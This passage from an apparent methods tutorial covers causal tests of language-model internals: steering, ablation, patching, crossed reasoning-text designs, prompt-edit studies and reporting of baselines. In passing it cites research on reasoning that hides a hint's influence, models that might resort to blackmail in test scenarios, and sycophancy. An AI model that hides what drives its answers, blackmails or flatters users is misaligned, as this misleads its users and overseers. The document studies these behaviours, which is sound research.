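In the earlier example, difficulty and a feature F both affected output uncertainty L and errors Y. F's true effect on errors was 0.5, but its coefficient was 1.0 when the regression omitted L and 0 when it included L. If the researcher sets F at random, F no longer depends on difficulty, and regressing Y on F alone gives 0.5. Adding L would still give 0, so the researcher needs to leave L out even after randomizing F.

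L is still worth recording as a further outcome, as are the logits and the response's length and text. Regressing L on F shows that the change raises output uncertainty by 0.5 for each unit of F. Covariates fixed before the change, such as prompt length, are optional but can make the estimate more precise.

### Steering, ablation and activation patching

Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this in four steps:

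1. Average the activations at the start of generation over the items in a category called "derail", do the same for the other items, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Rescale the difference to length 1.
3. While the model responds to a new prompt, add α times this vector to the activations at layer 40 and every token position. The number α sets the strength and direction of the push.
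4. Classify the responses in the same way as the original ones.

The model always picks its most probable token, so sampling cannot cause differences between runs. A run with α set to 0 tests whether the steering software produces different responses from the original software.

Ablation removes a component's normal contribution. The researcher runs the prompt, replaces the component's output with a fixed value such as zero or its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Mishra and colleagues' knockout of four attention heads was an ablation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the replacement value strongly affects which components appear influential, so a report of an ablation needs to state the value used.

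Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. As *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes it, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and an alternative one, and stores the component's output from the alternative run. The researcher then reruns the normal prompt with that stored output in place and compares the logits with those of the unmodified run. If switching the whole prompt changes the output from y to y′, and patching the component changes it from y to ỹ, Mueller and colleagues call y′ − y the total effect and ỹ − y the indirect effect. In this analysis, the prompt is the cause and the component is the mediator.

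A probe's score is a poor predictor of what any of these interventions will do. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models towards acknowledging a hint planted in the prompt. For Gemma-3 12B, this raised the acknowledgement rate by 0.26 on one set of questions but by only 0.10 and 0.06 on two others. Across four types of hint, the size of the effect showed no relationship with the probe's AUROC. Four types is a small sample, but the result is a reason to measure the effect instead of inferring it from a high probe score.

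### Crossing activations with text

Changing a model's activations can affect its answer indirectly, by changing the text it writes before answering. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering changed both the number of tokens models used for reasoning and their accuracy. The accuracy may have changed because the models reasoned for longer or shorter, or because the steering affected the answer directly. A researcher can separate these two effects by testing both steered and unsteered activations with each version of the reasoning text.

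Suppose a model has answered a question and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The model writes some reasoning and then keeps or changes its answer. The researcher runs it once normally and once with an uncertainty feature strengthened, and saves the reasoning from both runs. The researcher then feeds each saved text back to the model in the opposite condition, for the same question, and lets it write only the final answer. The table gives the share of runs in which the model changes its answer. **These numbers are invented.**

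| | Text from the unmodified run | Text from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Feature left alone | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Feature changed | 0.28 | 0.50 |

These shares give four quantities:

total change = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

part with the text fixed = 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08

part through the text = 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21

remainder = 0.30 − 0.08 − 0.21 = 0.01

The total of 0.30 is the effect of this change on these prompts. It does not show how much the feature contributes in ordinary runs, where it may rarely be that strong.

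With the original reasoning text, the effect that doesn't depend on a change in that text is 0.08. With the text from the changed run, it is 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09. Neither figure can be used to identify which later layers or tokens carry the effect. A nested test with the reasoning in its baseline would leave out the 0.21, which is most of the feature's effect here.

The 0.21 is the effect of giving an unmodified model the text that the change produced. "Feature left alone" means only that the researcher does not intervene on the uncertainty feature. The new text may activate the feature again, and the 0.21 includes any effect this has on the answer. The 0.21 does not show which words in the text matter.

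The remainder measures whether the change and its text reinforce each other. With 1,000 independent runs in each cell, its 95% interval would be about −0.05 to 0.07, so 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. The remainder can also be near zero because the two reinforce each other on some questions and weaken each other on others.

The share of the effect that appears to pass through the saved reasoning depends on where that text ends. If it already includes "so I'll switch to B", nearly all of the effect will appear to pass through it. The researcher should therefore end the text before the model states its answer, and should choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

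Researchers studying people cannot observe how a person in one state would act after saying exactly what they would have said in another. They have to estimate this using assumptions, such as those of sequential g-estimation. With a language model, they can transfer the whole text from one state to the other, so they don't have to assume that they have measured every common cause of the text and the answer.

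Published studies have used a similar method with hints in the prompt instead of changes to a feature. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how this effect builds up. They took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint made a particular wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each problem, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut its reasoning after each sentence, moved the text before the cut to a prompt with the same question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more text, and the rise was usually gradual.

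These results correspond to the 0.41 cell, measured at many cut-offs. However, Macar and colleagues chose only responses that had ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that led to an answer once tends to lead there again, even if no hint influenced it. To estimate the average effect through the text, a researcher would need to transfer randomly chosen responses from both conditions.

### What else the intervention changes

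Randomly assigning the intervention balances everything that came before it, but a steering vector meant to increase uncertainty may also change the model's tone or its tendency to agree with the user. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a common check, steering with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has a much smaller effect, general disturbance probably doesn't explain the result, but a related feature still could. A better comparison would steer the most plausible rival feature, such as agreeableness, and use probes to check which features each vector changes.

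Building the steering vector in several ways also helps. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, four methods produced effects between 0.24 and 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B on the same questions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one method, though all four vectors could change the same unwanted feature.

An intervention can also produce activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods all shifted activations away from their natural distribution. The paper shows why this matters with a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit and give totals of 0.25 or 0.5, while class-B inputs give a total of zero. The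 third unit is inactive for all these inputs.

Grant and colleagues then add the average difference between the classes to the activations for two class-B inputs. The totals become 0.5 and 0.25, the same values that natural class-A inputs produce. But for the first input, the whole total comes from the third unit. The intervention has changed the decision through a mechanism the network never uses on natural inputs, and this cannot be detected from the totals alone. In an extended version of the network, the same change has no further effect in some contexts and leads to a third class in others.

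Such a shift is not always harmful. If later layers ignore the unnatural part of the activations, it cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the changed activations lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Keeping each activation value within its usual range is not enough, because a combination of ordinary values may be unnatural. They also train interventions to stay closer to natural activations, which reduces the distance but does not guarantee that the intervention avoids activating a route the model does not normally use.

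Testing an intervention at several strengths can expose the more obvious failures. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards simply acknowledging what users had written when they did not want feedback. The share of suitable replies rose from 0.65 without steering to 0.82 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.98 at 1.0. At 1.5 the replies became incoherent, and the paper excludes that strength. This leaves the other comparisons intact, but excluding individual incoherent replies would distort them, because incoherence is a result of the steering. It is better to count incoherence as a separate outcome.

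In the crossed design, as with the inserted turns discussed earlier, the transferred text may not fit the state of the model that receives it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models might resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models or other runs had effects close to zero on the final decision. Sentences the model generated at that point had larger and more consistent effects. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the sentences from other sources had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11% of the model's own.

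Text from the same model and question should fit better than most of those insertions, but the 0.28 and 0.41 could still be wrong. The total of 0.30 does not have this problem because both of its runs use their own text. If the text from the changed run has too little effect on the unmodified model, 0.41 is too low, which makes the part through the text too small and the remainder too large by the same amount. A large positive remainder would therefore be a warning sign. Here it is only 0.01, but errors in the two cells could cancel out.

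A researcher can check whether the model assigns the transferred text a reasonable probability, as with a text reused across prompts. If the probability is too low, a weaker change to the feature may produce texts that are plausible in both conditions.

### CHIVE: predicting the effects of prompt edits

Another way to intervene is to edit the prompt, so that the model still computes its activations from ordinary text. But an edit can change many features at once, so it identifies the effect of the wording rather than the effect of a particular internal feature. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used prompt edits to test whether tools that read activations help to explain a model's behaviour.

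The system CHIVE searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), whose name and parameters suggest a range. Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake.

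Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Another language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It worked either from the transcript alone or from the transcript and up to five calls to one of three tools:

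- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short description.

The table shows the AUROC for three predictor models.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
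| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. Changing the number of calls or token positions made no difference for Opus, and the result was the same when the target was Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning.

The baseline includes the transcript, which contains both the prompt, which is upstream of Gemma's activations, and Gemma's response, which is downstream. Each claim also includes how often the behaviour occurred with the original prompt, measured by repeated sampling. This baseline is suitable for deciding whether the tools help an investigator who can already read the conversation.

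The tools added nothing to the predictions, but this would be weak evidence that activations do not contribute to the behaviour. A prompt can affect a response only through the model's activations, so the activations must carry the effect of every prompt edit that worked.

How the predictors used the tools may be part of the explanation. Gemini's AUROC fell by 0.139 with the natural-language autoencoder, although an ideal predictor could have ignored unhelpful information. The same tool made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

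A separate analysis of a subset of 952 claims depended less on the predictor's judgement. A language model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for clues that supported the proposed cause. These clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims.

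The predictors could read Gemma's activations but not change them, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. CHIVE provides no evidence against steering or patching. A prompt edit can also isolate the causes of its behaviours, but may not be able to isolate a cause such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that causal claims based on tools that read activations are only suggestive. They recommend checking these claims by changing the prompt or activations where possible, and comparing the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript.

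### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. They use refusal as their example:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at this layer predict refusal | An association between the activations and refusals | Whether refusal depends on them |
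| Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | An intervention on a set of prompts | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
| For this prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | A counterfactual for that run, with a statement of what stays fixed | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

A nested test provides evidence for the first kind of claim, and steering and patching provide evidence for the second. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a successful patch shows only that changing a component is enough to alter the behaviour. Changing other components might do the same, and the behaviour might survive without this one. Similarly, a vector that makes a model more polite lets a researcher control its politeness, but does not show that the model has an internal politeness variable that it normally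 uses.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. The ratings of claim strength relied largely on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors use in different ways. The figure is therefore evidence of ambiguous wording, not of how many findings are wrong.

In the invented example, the total of 0.30 supports the claim that strengthening the feature makes the model change its answer more often on these prompts, but not the claim that the feature explains why the model ordinarily changes its answer in 20% of runs. To test the second claim, the researcher would have to remove the feature from otherwise unmodified runs and see whether the 20% falls. If it does not, the feature may play no part in these changes, or another part of the model may produce them when the feature is missing.

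## Reading and reporting results under several baselines

When a study has recorded activations without changing them, readers have to judge the feature from increments, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion completely. In the following example, D is a question's difficulty, F the feature, L a one-number measure of the uncertainty in the outputs, and Y how wrong the answer is:

F = 0.6D + noise

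L = 0.5F + 0.5D + noise

Y = 0.5L + 0.3D + noise

All four variables have variance 1, and the noise terms are independent. The feature affects errors only through the outputs, so its total effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Four researchers with different baselines would get these results from the same data:

| Baseline | R² from the baseline | Coefficient on F | Increment from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.336 |
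| D | 0.490 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| L | 0.548 | −0.03 | 0.0004 |
| D and L | 0.580 | 0 | 0 |

**With no baseline**, the coefficient is 0.58, more than twice the true effect of 0.25. Difficulty correlates with the feature at 0.6 and has an effect of 0.55 on errors by routes that bypass the feature, which adds 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 to the coefficient.

**With D**, the coefficient is right. The increment is only 0.04 because it equals 0.25 squared times the 64% of the feature's variance that difficulty doesn't explain.

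**With L** as the control, holding the outputs fixed removes the feature's whole effect and leaves difficulty uncontrolled. The uncontrolled difficulty barely changes the estimate, because L is also a collider, and holding it fixed nearly cancels the link between the feature and difficulty. With 500 questions, the 95% interval for the coefficient would run from about −0.13 to 0.07, which excludes the true total effect of 0.25. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate.

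With D and L, zero is the correct estimate of the direct effect, but it doesn't estimate the total effect.

### Why the pattern cannot identify the graph

The four rows together suggest a feature that acts through the outputs, but a feature that does nothing can produce exactly the same rows. Suppose a second feature G, independent of difficulty and with variance 0.64, does the work:

F = 0.6D + G

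L = 0.8D + 0.5G + noise

Y = 0.5L + 0.3D + noise

Every correlation among D, F, L and Y is the same as before, so every row is the same. But F now reflects only difficulty and G, and changing it would have no effect on errors, so the coefficient of 0.25 with D in the baseline, which was right in the original example, is now wrong.

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) point out in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be separated only on conceptual grounds. In a language model, the order of computation provides some of those grounds, but it does not show whether F or G changed the logits. Steering F alone would show this, because the errors would change in the original example but not in this one.

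Most combinations of results fit at least two explanations:

| Increment over upstream covariates | Increment after adding outputs | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | About zero | The feature acts through the outputs | The outputs capture difficulty that the upstream covariates missed |
| Positive | Positive | The feature has a route that bypasses the outputs | The covariates measure difficulty with noise |
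| About zero | About zero | The feature has no effect | A covariate listed as upstream was a consequence of the feature |
| About zero | Positive | The outputs are a collider for the feature and unmeasured difficulty | A direct effect and an effect through the outputs cancel out |

Agreement between baselines is also weak reassurance, as the job-loss study showed. Reporting several baselines is still useful because each explanation in the table suggests a further check. For example, if the increment disappears when the researcher adds outputs to the baseline, they can look for a better measure of difficulty and test whether adding that measure alone also removes the increment.

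### Taking the outputs out of a real baseline

Li and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test without one group of covariates: the letter probabilities, the entropy measures and the agreement between repeated samples. The activations, questions and data splits stayed the same.

| Model | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | With activations | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Full | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
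| Qwen | Without the probability and sampling measures | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 |
| Llama | Full | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama | Without the probability and sampling measures | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |

With the reduced baseline, Qwen's increment became almost nine times as large, but the combined classifier got worse. A reader who saw only the increments could conclude that the detector had improved. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the increment alongside the scores of the baseline, the activations alone, and the two combined. For Qwen, the activations alone scored 0.829, slightly more than their combination with the reduced baseline, so the remaining covariates added nothing useful.

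Neither the increment of 0.257 nor the 0.029 estimates what an uncertainty feature does. The reduced baseline behind the 0.257 still includes the option the model chose, so it is not limited to upstream covariates. Its only information about difficulty comes from the wording of the question and options, so some of the 0.257 probably reflects difficulty. The 0.029 leaves out anything that an uncertainty feature contributed through the letter probabilities.

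Li and colleagues also checked whether the full baseline did at least as well as each of its parts. For Qwen, it scored 0.006 lower than the probability and sampling measures alone. The activations' gain over those measures is therefore about 0.023, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline. The extra 0.006 only makes up for the full baseline combining its parts imperfectly.

### Sycophancy across 741 checkpoints

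Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran nested tests in which they always entered behaviour before internal states. They wanted to know when a model acquires its own pattern of sycophancy, meaning which questions it gives way on when a user disagrees. They measured 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lines of development and used earlier checkpoints to predict the released model's pattern.

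Each trial presented a short moral account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and ran every account once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Every checkpoint therefore responded to the same earlier answer, so differences between the models' own first answers could not affect the comparison.

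Models also abandon planted verdicts without any pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B did so with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark. Two checkpoints could therefore seem to give way on the same accounts simply because their verdicts on those accounts were unstable. To separate instability from pressure, Huang and Cai took two sets of measurements at each checkpoint:

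- The **unpressured profile** contains the probability of a "wrong" verdict after the neutral remark and after no remark, for both planted verdicts and both orders of the answer options. That makes eight probabilities per account, each of which also enters as log-odds.
- The **pressure map** records, for each account, how much the user's opposing opinion raises the log-odds of abandoning the planted verdict, compared with the neutral remark.

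The outcome is the released model's pressure map over 240 accounts. The predictors are an earlier checkpoint's profile, then its pressure map, then its internal states, read at the last token and three quarters of the way through the layers. With SSE as the sum of squared errors on held-out accounts, the two gains are

behaviour's gain = 1 − SSE(profile, map) / SSE(profile)

states' gain = [SSE(profile, map) − SSE(profile, map, states)] / SSE(profile)

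Both are shares of the error that the profile leaves, so they can be added together.

The released model's own checkpoint after preference optimization (training towards preferred responses) was by far the best source. Across six released models, the behaviour of these checkpoints gave gains of 0.85 to 0.98, compared with at most 0.44 for the best sibling (a model trained from the same base by another route) and at most 0.15 for the base. Internal states increased the gain by up to 0.26 for siblings and up to 0.18 for bases, but by at most 0.02 for the 7B OLMo models' own preference-optimization checkpoints.

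A gain of 0.26 need not mean that the sibling's states contain something specific to the models' shared origin. Huang and Cai made the same predictions from the states of eight unrelated models. After they dropped the highest and lowest gains, the largest remaining gain was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the released model. The gains from the 32B siblings were clearly above this range. The evidence for the base models is weaker, because the intervals for their gains reach into the range or end at its edge.

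The states' gain also depended on the conversation's format. For one 7B sibling, it was 0.00 when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels marked the turns and 0.30 (interval 0.20 to 0.39) in the models' own chat format. Anyone making a general claim about what this sibling's states contain would need to explain that difference.

As in the case where Gemma watches other agents bargain, the outcome is another model's behaviour, so entering the outputs first does not hide an effect. Huang and Cai caution that being able to read this information does not show that a model uses it.

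### Order of entry

Another analysis in the same paper follows the OLMo-3 7B reasoning model through training, using slightly different covariates and the chat format. When the internal states were added directly after the profile, their predictive value rose at almost the same pace as the pressure map's. The states reached half of their later value after 17,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and the map after 19,000. When the states were added after the map, they reduced the remaining error by 0% to 29% during fine-tuning, by 17% after preference optimization, and not at all by the end of training.

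The states-first result describes when the states come to contain the pattern, and the behaviour-first result describes how far they are ahead of the checkpoint's behaviour. The final value had to be zero because the last checkpoint is the released model, whose pressure map is the outcome. The zero is not evidence that the states had lost the information.

In the four-baseline example, entering F before D credits F with 0.336 and D with 0.194. The opposite order credits D with 0.49 and F with 0.04. The total is 0.53 either way. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) likewise shows in a worked regression that removing one predictor's overlap with another beforehand leaves R² unchanged and only changes which of them explains the shared part.

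*Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes the usual procedure as "first come first serve" and recommends averaging over all orders, as *Shared circuits* does. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this averaging to a 1980 proposal that turned out to be an application of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

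Averaging over the orders in which predictors are added treats them evenly, but it does not answer a causal question. Over the six orders of F, D and L, F receives an average of 0.119 out of a total R² of 0.58. A third of the orders contribute the confounded 0.336, and half contribute almost nothing because L is already in the baseline. The average is useful for dividing up predictive credit when there is no reason to prefer one order. Here, the question and the order of computation usually provide a reason.

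### Choice of denominator

Researchers can report the same improvement as a share of the total variance in Y or of the variance the baseline left unexplained. With D in the baseline, the feature's increment of 0.04 is 4% of the total variance but 8% of the unexplained variance.

The gap can be much wider. In three of Huang and Cai's series, the released models' unpressured profiles left between 26% and 79% of the variance in their pressure maps unexplained. A perfect predictor would therefore have raised R² by anywhere from 0.26 to 0.79. Dividing the increase by the unexplained share, as behaviour's gain does, always gives a perfect predictor a score of 1. This is a version of the headroom correction described earlier, with the profile as the floor.

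Huang and Cai also report the states' gain as a share of the error left by the profile and the pressure map together:

share of remaining error removed = states' gain / (1 − behaviour's gain)

For the 7B models' own preference-optimization checkpoints, this share is 0.25 to 0.28, although the states' gain is at most 0.02. The shares in the other rows below follow from the paper's rounded gains.

| Source of the prediction | Behaviour's gain | States' gain | Share of remaining error removed |
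|---|---|---|---|
| 32B siblings | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 to 0.33 |
| 32B base | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.18 | about 0.2 |
| 7B Instruct model's own fine-tuning checkpoint | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 7B models' own preference-optimization checkpoints | 0.92 to 0.93 | at most 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.28 |

The 32B siblings are at least 13 times as informative as the preference-optimization checkpoints when measured by the states' gain, but only slightly more informative when measured by the share of remaining error. On that second measure, they are also less informative than the fine-tuning checkpoint. The gain matters more for deciding whether reading activations would noticeably improve a prediction, while the share of remaining error matters more for judging whether the states contain much of the information missing from the behaviour.

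A small denominator also magnifies noise. When Huang and Cai shuffled the outcomes, so that any predictive gain from the states was due to chance, the gain still reached 0.016 for some of these sources. A chance gain of that size would be 20% of the 0.08 error that behaviour leaves at a preference-optimization checkpoint. The 0.25 to 0.28 therefore needs its own interval before anyone relies on it.

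The result also depends on the scale of the outcome. For the released OLMo-3 7B Instruct model, the unpressured profile explained 90% of the pressure map in probabilities but only 21% in log-odds. When the model already gives way almost every time on an account, the probability has little room to rise, so the profile predicts a small effect there almost automatically. Huang and Cai used log-odds for this reason and reported probabilities as a check.

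### What to report

A report of a nested test should contain the following:

1. **The question**, in the written form suggested earlier. State whether the researcher fixed it before seeing any results.
2. **The site**, with the layer, the token position, the prompt format and the earliest token at which the feature could have appeared. Explain how the researcher chose the layer. Li and colleagues set theirs in advance at 70% of the model's depth, which avoids the advantage of picking the best of many.
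3. **A table of covariates**, placing each one upstream or downstream of the feature, with the reason, any doubt about the placement, and how reliably the covariate measures what it stands for.
4. **Results under at least two baselines**, one with only upstream covariates and an extended one that adds the outputs. For each, give the baseline score, the combined score, the increment and the share of remaining error removed, along with the score of the activations alone. If the test concerns a single feature, add its coefficient and the share of its variance that the covariates leave.
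5. **The data splits.** Keep all responses to a question, and all questions from a template, in the same fold, and choose every setting within the training folds. Also name anything the folds still share. In one of Li and colleagues' identifier tests, over 93% of the test statements appeared word for word in the training data, because different prompts can lead to the same identifier. The result does not show how well the method works on new identifiers.
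6. **A paired bootstrap by item.** Draw questions at random with replacement, include every response to each question drawn, score both predictors on that same sample, and subtract. The middle 95% of the differences over thousands of draws is the interval for the increment. If the predictors are not refitted each time, the interval leaves out variation from training them. In Huang and Cai's study it also leaves out variation between training runs, since each model was trained once.
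7. **The smallest increment that would matter**, chosen in advance with a reason. Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.02 before looking at the labels, but acknowledge that nothing outside the study supports that value.

The threshold makes it possible to describe small and null results accurately:

| Interval for the increment | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Includes zero and values above the threshold | "The data do not settle whether activations improve prediction over these covariates." |
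| Includes zero and stays below the threshold | "Any improvement over these covariates is probably too small to matter for this use." |
| Above zero but below the threshold | "Activations improve prediction over these covariates, by less than the amount that would matter." |

The first wording is the right one for Mishra and colleagues' interval of −0.001 to 0.137, at any threshold below 0.137. It would be wrong to write "activations add nothing", or to write "activations add 0.067" without the interval. The last wording is the right one for Li and colleagues' result for Qwen on the identifier task, which has an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0028. Subhnil and colleagues use similar wording for a head-to-head comparison. They report that their probe, which scored 0.81, beats a classifier on the text, which scored 0.78 and 0.77, but not by the margin they had set.

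All three wordings name the covariates because a null result applies only to the baseline that produced it. If the increment is clear over the upstream covariates but disappears when the outputs are added, the report should give both results in the same sentence. The four-baseline example could be reported as, "The feature predicted errors beyond question difficulty (coefficient 0.25, increment 0.04) but not beyond difficulty and output uncertainty together. This would happen if the feature acted through the outputs or if another feature affected both it and the outputs."
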